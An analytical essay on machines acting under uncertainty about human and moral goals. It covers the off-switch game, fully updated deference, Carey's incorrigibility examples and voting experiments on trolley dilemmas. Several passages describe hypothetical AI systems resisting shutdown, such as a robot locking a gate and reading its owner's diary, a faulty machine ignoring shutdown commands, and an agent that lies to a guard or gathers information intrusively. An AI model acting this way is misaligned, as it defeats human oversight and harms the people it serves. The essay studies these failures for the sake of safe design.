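Designers can make a machine too unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy indication of what a customer wants. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Making it less sure than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful to the customer, especially when it had more acts to choose from.

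The human's error rate also depends on the question. The owner is a good judge of whether she wants her own tree, but if the robot's goal is to do what is morally right, her answer is only as useful as her moral judgement. The cook, who is almost evenly divided between two theories, could do very little to help her kitchen robot decide whether boiling the crabs is wrong.

### Fully updated deference

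A machine gains less from asking people as it learns more. If it defers only because they know something about its objective that it doesn't, it has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this objection the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, explains the objection with a machine that has three theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer rushes to switch it off. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two equally likely theories. If it picks one, or makes half of each, it can expect only half the possible value. If it is shut down, people will pursue what they really want, so it should allow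 the shutdown if they would achieve more than half the possible value.

But the machine can also refuse to be switched off, find out which of the two theories is right, and then make paperclips or staples accordingly. By its own estimate, this is better than being switched off, even if people want neither. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still unsure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U. If there were others, they wrote, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Suppose the gardening robot's owner errs 5 per cent of the time, so that asking her is worth about 32. The robot could instead lock the garden gate to keep her away from the switch and read her diary, which would settle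 the question but reduce the payoff by 1. That plan is worth 34, which is more than asking her, so the robot should lock the gate.

In that case the robot at least ends up doing what she wants. The objection is more serious when none of the robot's candidates is correct. Suppose the owner wants to keep the tree because owls nest in it, but the robot's candidates cover only light and fruit. After watching her trim hedges for a year, the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that she would rather have the light. She shouts at it to stop. If it thinks she gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, it will conclude that she has probably made a mistake and that felling the tree is still worth about 38.

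Russell replied to the blog post, arguing among other things that learning human values is real progress, even if designers still have to specify how the machine learns them. He compared this to writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct, which does more than move the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning what people want is probably much simpler than a full description of what they want. But he said this does not help with shutdown, because a machine with a perfect rule would do what we want without needing to be switched off, and a machine with an imperfect rule would pursue the wrong objective and resist being switched off.

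Yudkowsky seems right about this. We can prove that a square-root algorithm is correct because we can say exactly what a square root is. We have no comparable definition of what the owner wants, so we need the off switch in case the learning rule is wrong.

Russell also maintained that the machine would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. He stressed that it should start with weak assumptions about what people want and converge gradually.

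Weak assumptions would help in the case of the owls. Suppose the robot had kept a 5 per cent probability that felling the tree was bad for some reason it hadn't thought of. A year of hedge-trimming shouldn't lower that probability much, since someone who cares about owls may trim her hedges in the same way. When the owner shouts, felling the tree has an expected value of about −59, so the robot stops. But it may not stop unless the designers include this possibility, give it enough weight, and make sure that the robot treats her shouting as evidence for it.

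A machine might also never become certain of a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that watching someone who acts as though the machine weren't there may not reveal her goal, however rational she is. Suppose a woman who wants fresh air will open the window, while one who wants to be cooler is equally likely to open the window or turn on a fan. If a robot initially considers the two goals equally likely and then sees her open the window, its probability that she wants fresh air rises only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

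This kind of lasting doubt doesn't solve the shutdown problem. If the robot expects to learn nothing more from the woman, it will act on its average reward function and has no more reason to defer to her than if it were certain.

### Errors in the machine's own model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have the same effect. "Corrigible" is the usual word for a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down.

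In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the machine initially assigns the two values equal probability. So the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine score the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A machine with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, and both are more than the safe action is worth. It has the right probabilities for θ and learns from the human's orders, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice.

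The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the payoff by 50 each time, which reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since no other case can be worth more than 2, the human would do better not to use the machine. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores that too.

The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume that the machine has the correct probabilities for its objective. Another proposal was to have the machine follow orders for a trial period and let it act independently only if its model predicted those orders. Carey's counterexample is a machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts every order during the trial, then performs the bad action once it acts independently.

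If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the machine disobeys. This is worth 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, so its expected value is 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid situations in which the command is available if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it shut down when nothing is wrong. A reward exactly equal to what it would otherwise expect to receive makes it indifferent to shutdown, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the command is enough to make it do so.

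Carey therefore argues for a shutdown module that is small enough to verify and can override everything else the machine does. Even if its reward function and probabilities are badly wrong, the machine should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system could be described within the assistance-game framework.

This suggests using different rules for asking and for shutdown. Expected value is a reasonable guide to when the robot should interrupt its owner with a question. But we want an off switch partly because the robot's calculations may be wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on them. A robot that always obeys will also obey mistaken commands, but the resulting loss can be small. If the robot is rightly 99 per cent sure about the tree, it loses about 1.7 out of 48.7 in expected value by always obeying an owner who errs 5 per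 cent of the time.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption.

In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant doesn't. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

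| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She says no on version 1.0, where running it would be worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where running it would be worth 2. The expected value of always asking is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only when it has the other code. She can then infer which code it has when it asks, and she says yes only if she has version 2.0. The expected value is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, which is the best the two of them can do. So even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking her.

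The machine still defers if the human knows everything the machine knows, even if neither knows everything that matters. It also still defers if it can tell her everything it has observed. If she can tell the machine everything she has observed, the machine never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, sensible precautions can make the machine ask less often. Garber and colleagues describe a similar game in which the assistant should always ask if the woman knows only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2. If she knows the full number, the best expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant can achieve it only by running one kind of code without asking. Giving the machine less information or letting it send more messages can also make it ask less often. In some games, adding one possible message changes the best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

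These results assume that the human is rational, that asking is free, that she and the machine share the same payoffs, and that they play only once. The machine avoids asking only when this gives the human a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues still see a reason to worry, because the payoffs may leave out part of what she cares about. For example, she might want to approve every deletion herself.

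### Machines that avoid information

Neth also questions whether every machine would choose to learn. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but a designer might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes or uses imprecise probabilities. Such machines sometimes choose not to learn, partly because the evidence might mislead them.

An extremely cautious gardening robot might judge each option only by its worst possible result. If its owner might say yes by mistake, asking could lead to a result of −80, while switching off guarantees 0, so the robot switches itself off instead of asking. This protects the tree, but it means that making a machine more cautious does not always make it more willing to consult people.

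Even a machine built to maximise expected utility may not be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced machine would probably realise that its reasoning can fail. Neth argues that if there is any chance of such a failure, there are situations where refusing free information maximises expected utility.

Neth concludes that proving machines will defer requires strong assumptions, which real machines may not satisfy. Weaker assumptions cover more machines but don't guarantee deference. He accepts that machines might still defer in nearly all cases, but he sees no good reason to be confident of this, and a single failure could be irreversible.

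### Harmful ways of learning

A machine can also give too much weight to getting information. Suppose the gardening robot's owner is away and phoning her would lower the value of the outcome by 2, so asking is worth 33. The robot could instead saw off a branch in view of her security camera. If her reaction reliably reveals what she wants, and the damage subtracts 3 only if she wants to keep the tree, which has a probability of 0.3, this is worth 35 − (0.3 × 3) = 34.1. On this calculation, the robot should saw off the branch rather than phone her. Reading her diary would be better still if none of the robot's candidate reward functions counted her privacy.

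The value-of-information calculation includes harm done while learning only if the machine's candidate reward functions already count that harm. A builder could add a penalty for every intrusion she can think of, but the robot will give no weight to any she overlooks. She could instead allow only certain ways of learning, such as asking the owner or observing what the owner does in the garden. The robot would then learn more slowly, and it would sometimes have to leave the tree standing until the owner came home.

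## Testing the rule in built systems

The gardening robot is imaginary, so its probabilities and scores could be any that made the arithmetic clear. Researchers who build a machine that chooses under moral uncertainty have to decide where its numbers come from, and can then check how it uses them.

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian argued that we should design machines to be fundamentally uncertain about morality, because moral philosophers disagree so widely. *Minds and Machines Special Edition Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, by Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, introduces his paper and describes the procedure he favoured, William MacAskill's credence-weighted vote among moral theories.

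Boddington and colleagues have several doubts about this procedure. It seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being the correct one, which many moral theorists would dispute. Asking whether the vote is fair may also move the question from ethics to politics, where the aim is to settle the claims of people who disagree. Bogosian accepted that such a machine would make some errors but saw no alternative, and Boddington and colleagues reply that designers could always keep a human in the loop.

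Putting a human in the loop makes someone responsible for the decision, but that person may be as uncertain as the system. The point about politics is stronger, because a vote can be fair to the people it represents even if its result doesn't depend on which moral theory is true.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, take the numbers from people. They assume that a society's moral views fall into a few classes with distinct preferences, which they represent with a statistical model of choice. A system uncertain between the classes sometimes chose a different policy from a morally certain one, but this doesn't show which system chose better.

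Choice data also leave the problem of scale unsolved, because people who choose consistently look like people with more at stake, as in the example of the owner who usually went round her lawn. If a designer added up the classes' scores without correcting for this, consistent people would get more influence.

### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman point out that Bogosian provided no concrete algorithms or experiments, and they provide some of their own.

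They trained agents in small simulated worlds made of square tiles. A trolley moves one tile to the right at each step. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto another track. In one version the agent can also push a large man in front of it. Ecoffet and Lehman chose the scores, where X is the number of people on the main track:

| Dilemma | Act | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
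|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Let the trolley hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Classic | Switch it towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| Double | Let the trolley hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Double | Switch it towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |

The agent receives its credences as input and doesn't revise them. After training the agent, Ecoffet and Lehman recorded its choice for 300 ways of dividing credence between the theories and 300 values of X between 1 and 10.

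Maximising expected choiceworthiness is easy to program, since the designer can train the agent on the expected score. In the classic trolley dilemma with ten people on the track, the agent should switch as long as its credence in deontology is below 0.9. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten leaves its preferences the same, but the agent should then switch only if that credence is below about 0.47. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents showed the same dependence on scale.

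To avoid it, they tried two voting methods. In Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and is trained to get the best result for it. The programs start with equal budgets of votes, which they can spend for or against any act, and the agent weights their votes by credence. Unlike in the Nash bargaining that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proposed, the programs compete and make no deals.

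In the classic trolley problem, each program uses its whole budget of votes on its preferred act, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether there are two people on the track or ten. When Ecoffet and Lehman made one budget cover two trolley problems, the programs saved some votes for the second if few people were at risk in the first, so the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome.

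Nash voting also misses compromises. In the double dilemma, switching is second best on both theories if X is above 2. With ten people on the track, and taking the scores as they stand, switching has the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever the credence in deontology is between 0.25 and about 0.89. Apart from small errors, Nash voting always chose to push the man or do nothing. It occasionally chose to switch when the programs had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which made tactical voting harder.

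### Variance voting and what it depends on

Variance voting replaces tactical votes with each theory's actual scores, rescaled to equal variance. In the experiments, it found the compromise and switched more readily as the number of people grew.

This second result arises because Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent encounters, so the exchange rate stays the same when more people are on the track. By contrast, variance scaling ignored the stakes when the cook had only two dinners to choose from.

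The rate then depends on what the agent encountered in training. Suppose for simplicity that it only ever faces the classic choice, that X is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, and that it divides its credence equally between deontology and utilitarianism. The gap between the two acts is always 1 under deontology, and its root-mean-square size under utilitarianism is about 5.2, so the agent should switch if X is above about 6.2. If X had ranged from 1 to 100 in training, the agent should switch only if X is above about 58. It would then let the trolley hit ten people to spare one, even though its theories and credences were the same as before.

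The choice also depends on which options are available. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" act, which scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. No agent ever chose it, but once it was available, agents using variance voting left the switch alone in many cases where they had previously used it. The new act stretched one theory's scores more than the other's, as the lake did in the example of the landowner's marsh. Adding it did not affect Nash voting.

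Another failure appeared only because the agent had to act in steps. In this version, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. Lying doesn't affect the agent's score under utilitarianism but lowers it by 0.5 under deontology. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard method, it often lied to the guard and then didn't push, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism.

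The method had estimated the value of lying for each theory as though that theory would also control the next step. Utilitarianism therefore strongly supported the lie, but deontology then prevailed when the agent had to decide whether to push. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by estimating what the agent would actually do next. An agent that planned with a single combined reward wouldn't have the problem, because the same scores would govern both steps.

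Variance voting can also fail to settle on any policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which two equally probable theories favour different paths. Each path leads to a further choice with more at stake according to the theory that favoured it. Taking that path raises the theory's average variance to 1,300, against 1,252 for the other, and so reduces its influence. The other theory then wins, the agent changes path, and the same thing happens in reverse. Taking each path half the time would be stable, but their training method can't produce such a policy.

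They considered choosing a theory by lottery, with chances equal to the credences, and rejected it. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours shutting down the internet forever, a single draw is unlikely to select it. But an agent that holds a new lottery at every step has a 63 per cent chance of selecting it at least once within 1,000 steps. Lloyd's lotteries have the same serious problem if a machine uses them often. Holding one lottery over whole policies would help, though the risk would still add up if many teams deployed machines and each team held its own lottery.

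These experiments are useful because they revealed problems, such as the pointless lie, that are easy to miss in a table of one-off choices. They are weak as measurements because each map of choices comes from one training run, and where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman used the map they judged most representative. The agents followed each rule because the researchers programmed them to, so their behaviour is not evidence that any of the rules is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman don't claim that it is, and suggest that different rules may suit different problems.

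### Judging plans by how they might look afterwards

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, built a planner that uses hypothetical retrospection instead of credences in theories. This is the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea that we should judge a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome.

The planner works as follows:

1. The designer describes the possible states, the acts, how likely each act is to lead to each state, and how many steps there are.
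2. She supplies moral theories, which need not all use numbers. A utilitarian theory adds up welfare, while a ban on stealing might only record whether a plan has any chance of involving theft.
3. She ranks the theories. A tie can mean that she is uncertain between them.
4. The planner sets aside every plan that is worse than another on some theory and better on none.
5. It counts the objections to each remaining plan and chooses the plan with the lowest probability-weighted total.

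An outcome of a plan leads to an objection if, according to some moral theory, a rival plan could have turned out better and had better prospects from the start. The planner ignores the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the original plan.

For example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it may later regret that it could have saved lives, and it could have foreseen this. If it researches the drug and fails, there is no objection, because the risk was reasonable.

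Kolker and colleagues present this as an alternative to maximising expected utility, but if utilitarianism is the only theory, the two always agree. The plan with the highest expected utility can't face an objection, because no other plan has a higher expected utility. Every other plan faces at least one objection, because a plan with higher expected utility must have some outcome that is better than one of the lower-ranked plan's outcomes.

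The methods differ when there are several theories. Objections depend only on which plan is better, not on how much better, so the planner needs no exchange rate between theories, but it also ignores the stakes. If the cook ranked her two theories equally, there would be one objection to the stew and one to the crab, and the planner would treat the dinners as tied however terrible boiling the crabs might be.

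### The stolen insulin

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a hypothetical case in which a man called Hal has lost his insulin and may die before more arrives in 200 minutes. His neighbour Carla has some. Hal can wait, or go to her house, search for it and take it. Each step lasts ten minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying at each step and Carla a 10 per cent chance. Hal may also be caught on the way.

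One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. Kolker and colleagues could add an absolute ban on stealing. The objection score in the table is the probability-weighted total from the fifth step, and the times are averages over five runs on a laptop:

| Theories | Chosen plan | Objection score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla tied | Steal | 0.109 | 52 ms |
| Carla ranked first | Wait | 0 | 53 ms |
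| Hal ranked first | Steal | 0 | 66 ms |
| Hal, Carla and the ban tied | Steal | 0.237 | 70 ms |

The planner responds sensibly to the ranking. When Carla comes first, Hal may not put her at any risk. When the ban on stealing is tied with the other theories, he still steals, but his doing so raises more objections. In another run, a theory that allows stealing with compensation leads him to leave Carla as much money as he can.

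We can't tell from these results whether retrospection is better than taking an expectation. Stealing gives Hal an expected score of −8.93 and Carla −1.10, while waiting gives them −10.21 and 0. The totals are −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting, so adding the scores also favors stealing. A better test would include a case where the two methods recommend different acts.

The planner also can't represent someone who is 60 per cent confident in one theory and 40 per cent in another, because it can only rank a theory above, below or level with its rival. So the experiment could not test the effect of varying credence.

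The planner is likely to be slow on larger problems. The example has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner examined at least 243 of them. Because the number of ways a plan can turn out may grow exponentially, Kolker and colleagues expect running time and memory use to grow exponentially too. They recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Credences that change with the robot's limits

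Szabo and Modgil do use credences, but their firefighting robot exists only in worked examples. They don't collect the credences either, but assume that researchers have already used simulated dilemmas, like those in the Moral Machine experiment (a large survey about self-driving cars), to find out what share of people favour each theory.

They then adjust these credences separately for each act. A number between 0 and 1 represents how well a theory copes with the circumstances, such as the robot's limited computing power. One method multiplies the credence by this number, and a more cautious one takes the smaller of the two. They then rescale the results to sum to 1.

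Suppose 60 per cent of people favour utilitarianism and 40 per cent deontology. Because the robot can't forecast the blockade well, utilitarianism gets a reliability of 0.1 for saving the insulin, and deontology gets 1. Multiplying each theory's share of support by its reliability gives 0.06 and 0.4. Scaled to sum to 1, these become credences of about 0.13 and 0.87. The cautious method gives 0.2 and 0.8. For saving the patient, where both theories are reliable, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

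The adjustment makes no difference to the choice in this example. Szabo and Modgil score saving the insulin at 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology, and saving the patient at 0 on utilitarianism and 3 on deontology. Without the adjustment, saving the insulin has an expected score of 0.6 and saving the patient has 1.2, so the robot should save the patient either way.

In the other example, the adjustment does change the choice, and the robot saves the patient even though both theories favour the insulin. One theory is ordinary utilitarianism, and the other follows rules where it has them and calculates where it doesn't. Both have to calculate the value of the insulin, so both get a reliability of 0.1 for it. Reducing both credences by the same factor and then rescaling them restores the original 0.6 and 0.4, so the insulin's expected score stays at 2.2 despite the unreliable forecast.

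With this adjustment, giving the robot a faster processor would raise its credence in utilitarianism, although nobody would have learned anything about ethics. It seems better to say that the faster processor makes utilitarianism easier to use, not more probable.

Szabo and Modgil could reply that their credences represent how many people want the robot to use a theory, not how likely the theory is to be true. They cite psychological research suggesting that people find utilitarian calculation less appropriate when outcomes are more uncertain. That reply is fair, but then we should ask people what they want the robot to do when its forecasts are poor, instead of deriving the answer from a formula.

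If morality has to be able to guide us, as some philosophers think, a theory's difficulty might count against it. But that would lower our credence in the theory for every act, not only for saving insulin during a blockade.

Smith's ranked principles suggest another approach. A utilitarian robot that can't forecast the blockade can fall back on a simpler utilitarian principle, such as following whichever policy has saved the most lives in similar fires. Utilitarianism would then keep its share of influence, and the robot would use the best version it could apply.

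### Whether a language model's choices match its words

We know which rule the agent follows in the trolley experiments because researchers programmed the rule into it. It is harder to tell which rule a language model follows, because it can generate a statement that it is 60 per cent confident in some moral theory without that figure affecting what it does.

Published documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are evidence of how developers want their models to behave. To find out whether a model weighs moral theories by their probabilities, we have to look at its choices.

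Szabo and Modgil imagine a language model that helps Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She prefers Malaga because of its lower carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she previously chose destinations with better-value hotels, and she explains that sustainability matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant can use her explanation in future conversations. But the credences are Sally's, so even if the assistant worked perfectly, that would only show that it could learn how she weighs her values.

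A researcher could test how a model weighs competing moral views by varying the stakes of a choice. In an invented example, a model's stated confidence is 40 per cent that animals matter morally and 60 per cent that only people do. The researcher asks it to choose between a plan that saves a family some money and one that spares some animals from harm. She increases the number of animals until the model changes its answer, at 30.

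This single result fits the expectation rule only because we can pick an exchange rate that makes it fit. If the family's savings are worth the same on both views, sparing one animal must be worth a twelfth as much as the savings, since 0.4 × 30 ÷ 12 = 1. Now suppose the model reads some arguments and its stated confidence falls to 20 per cent. If it follows the rule and keeps the same exchange rate, it should change its answer at 60 animals. If it still changes at 30, its stated confidence isn't affecting its choice in the way the rule requires. If it were following its favourite theory, it would never have chosen to spare the animals.

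The researcher would need to repeat this at several levels of confidence, because harm to 60 animals might not be twice as bad as harm to 30. She should also avoid simply telling the model to suppose it is 20 per cent confident, because a right answer may then show only that the model can multiply.

### What a convincing test would report

A test of whether any system follows the expectation rule, and of how well the rule works in it, should report the following:

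- **Cases where rival rules disagree.** In the classic trolley dilemma with two people on the track, the expectation rule and the favourite-theory rule agree at every credence. With ten people and the original scores, they disagree whenever the credence in deontology is between 0.5 and 0.9, so that is where to test.
- **Changes in credence.** The report should give the credence at which each choice changes, next to the one the rule predicts, for both low and high stakes.
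- **Changes in scale.** Researchers should multiply one theory's scores by 2, 10 and 100, record which choices change, and explain why they chose the original scale.
- **Changes in the options.** They should add duplicates and terrible options that the system never chooses, and check whether its choice between the original acts stays the same.
- **Changes in training.** They should retrain the system on milder and more serious dilemmas, then test both versions on the same choices.
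- **Unfinished plans.** In tasks with several steps, they should count how often the system does something wrong for the sake of a later act that it doesn't perform, like lying to the guard.
- **Repeated runs.** They should report how much the results vary between training runs, or between different wordings of a question for a language model.
- **Where the numbers came from.** Whoever sets the credences and scores should do so before seeing what they recommend, and people who had no part in setting them should judge the resulting choices.
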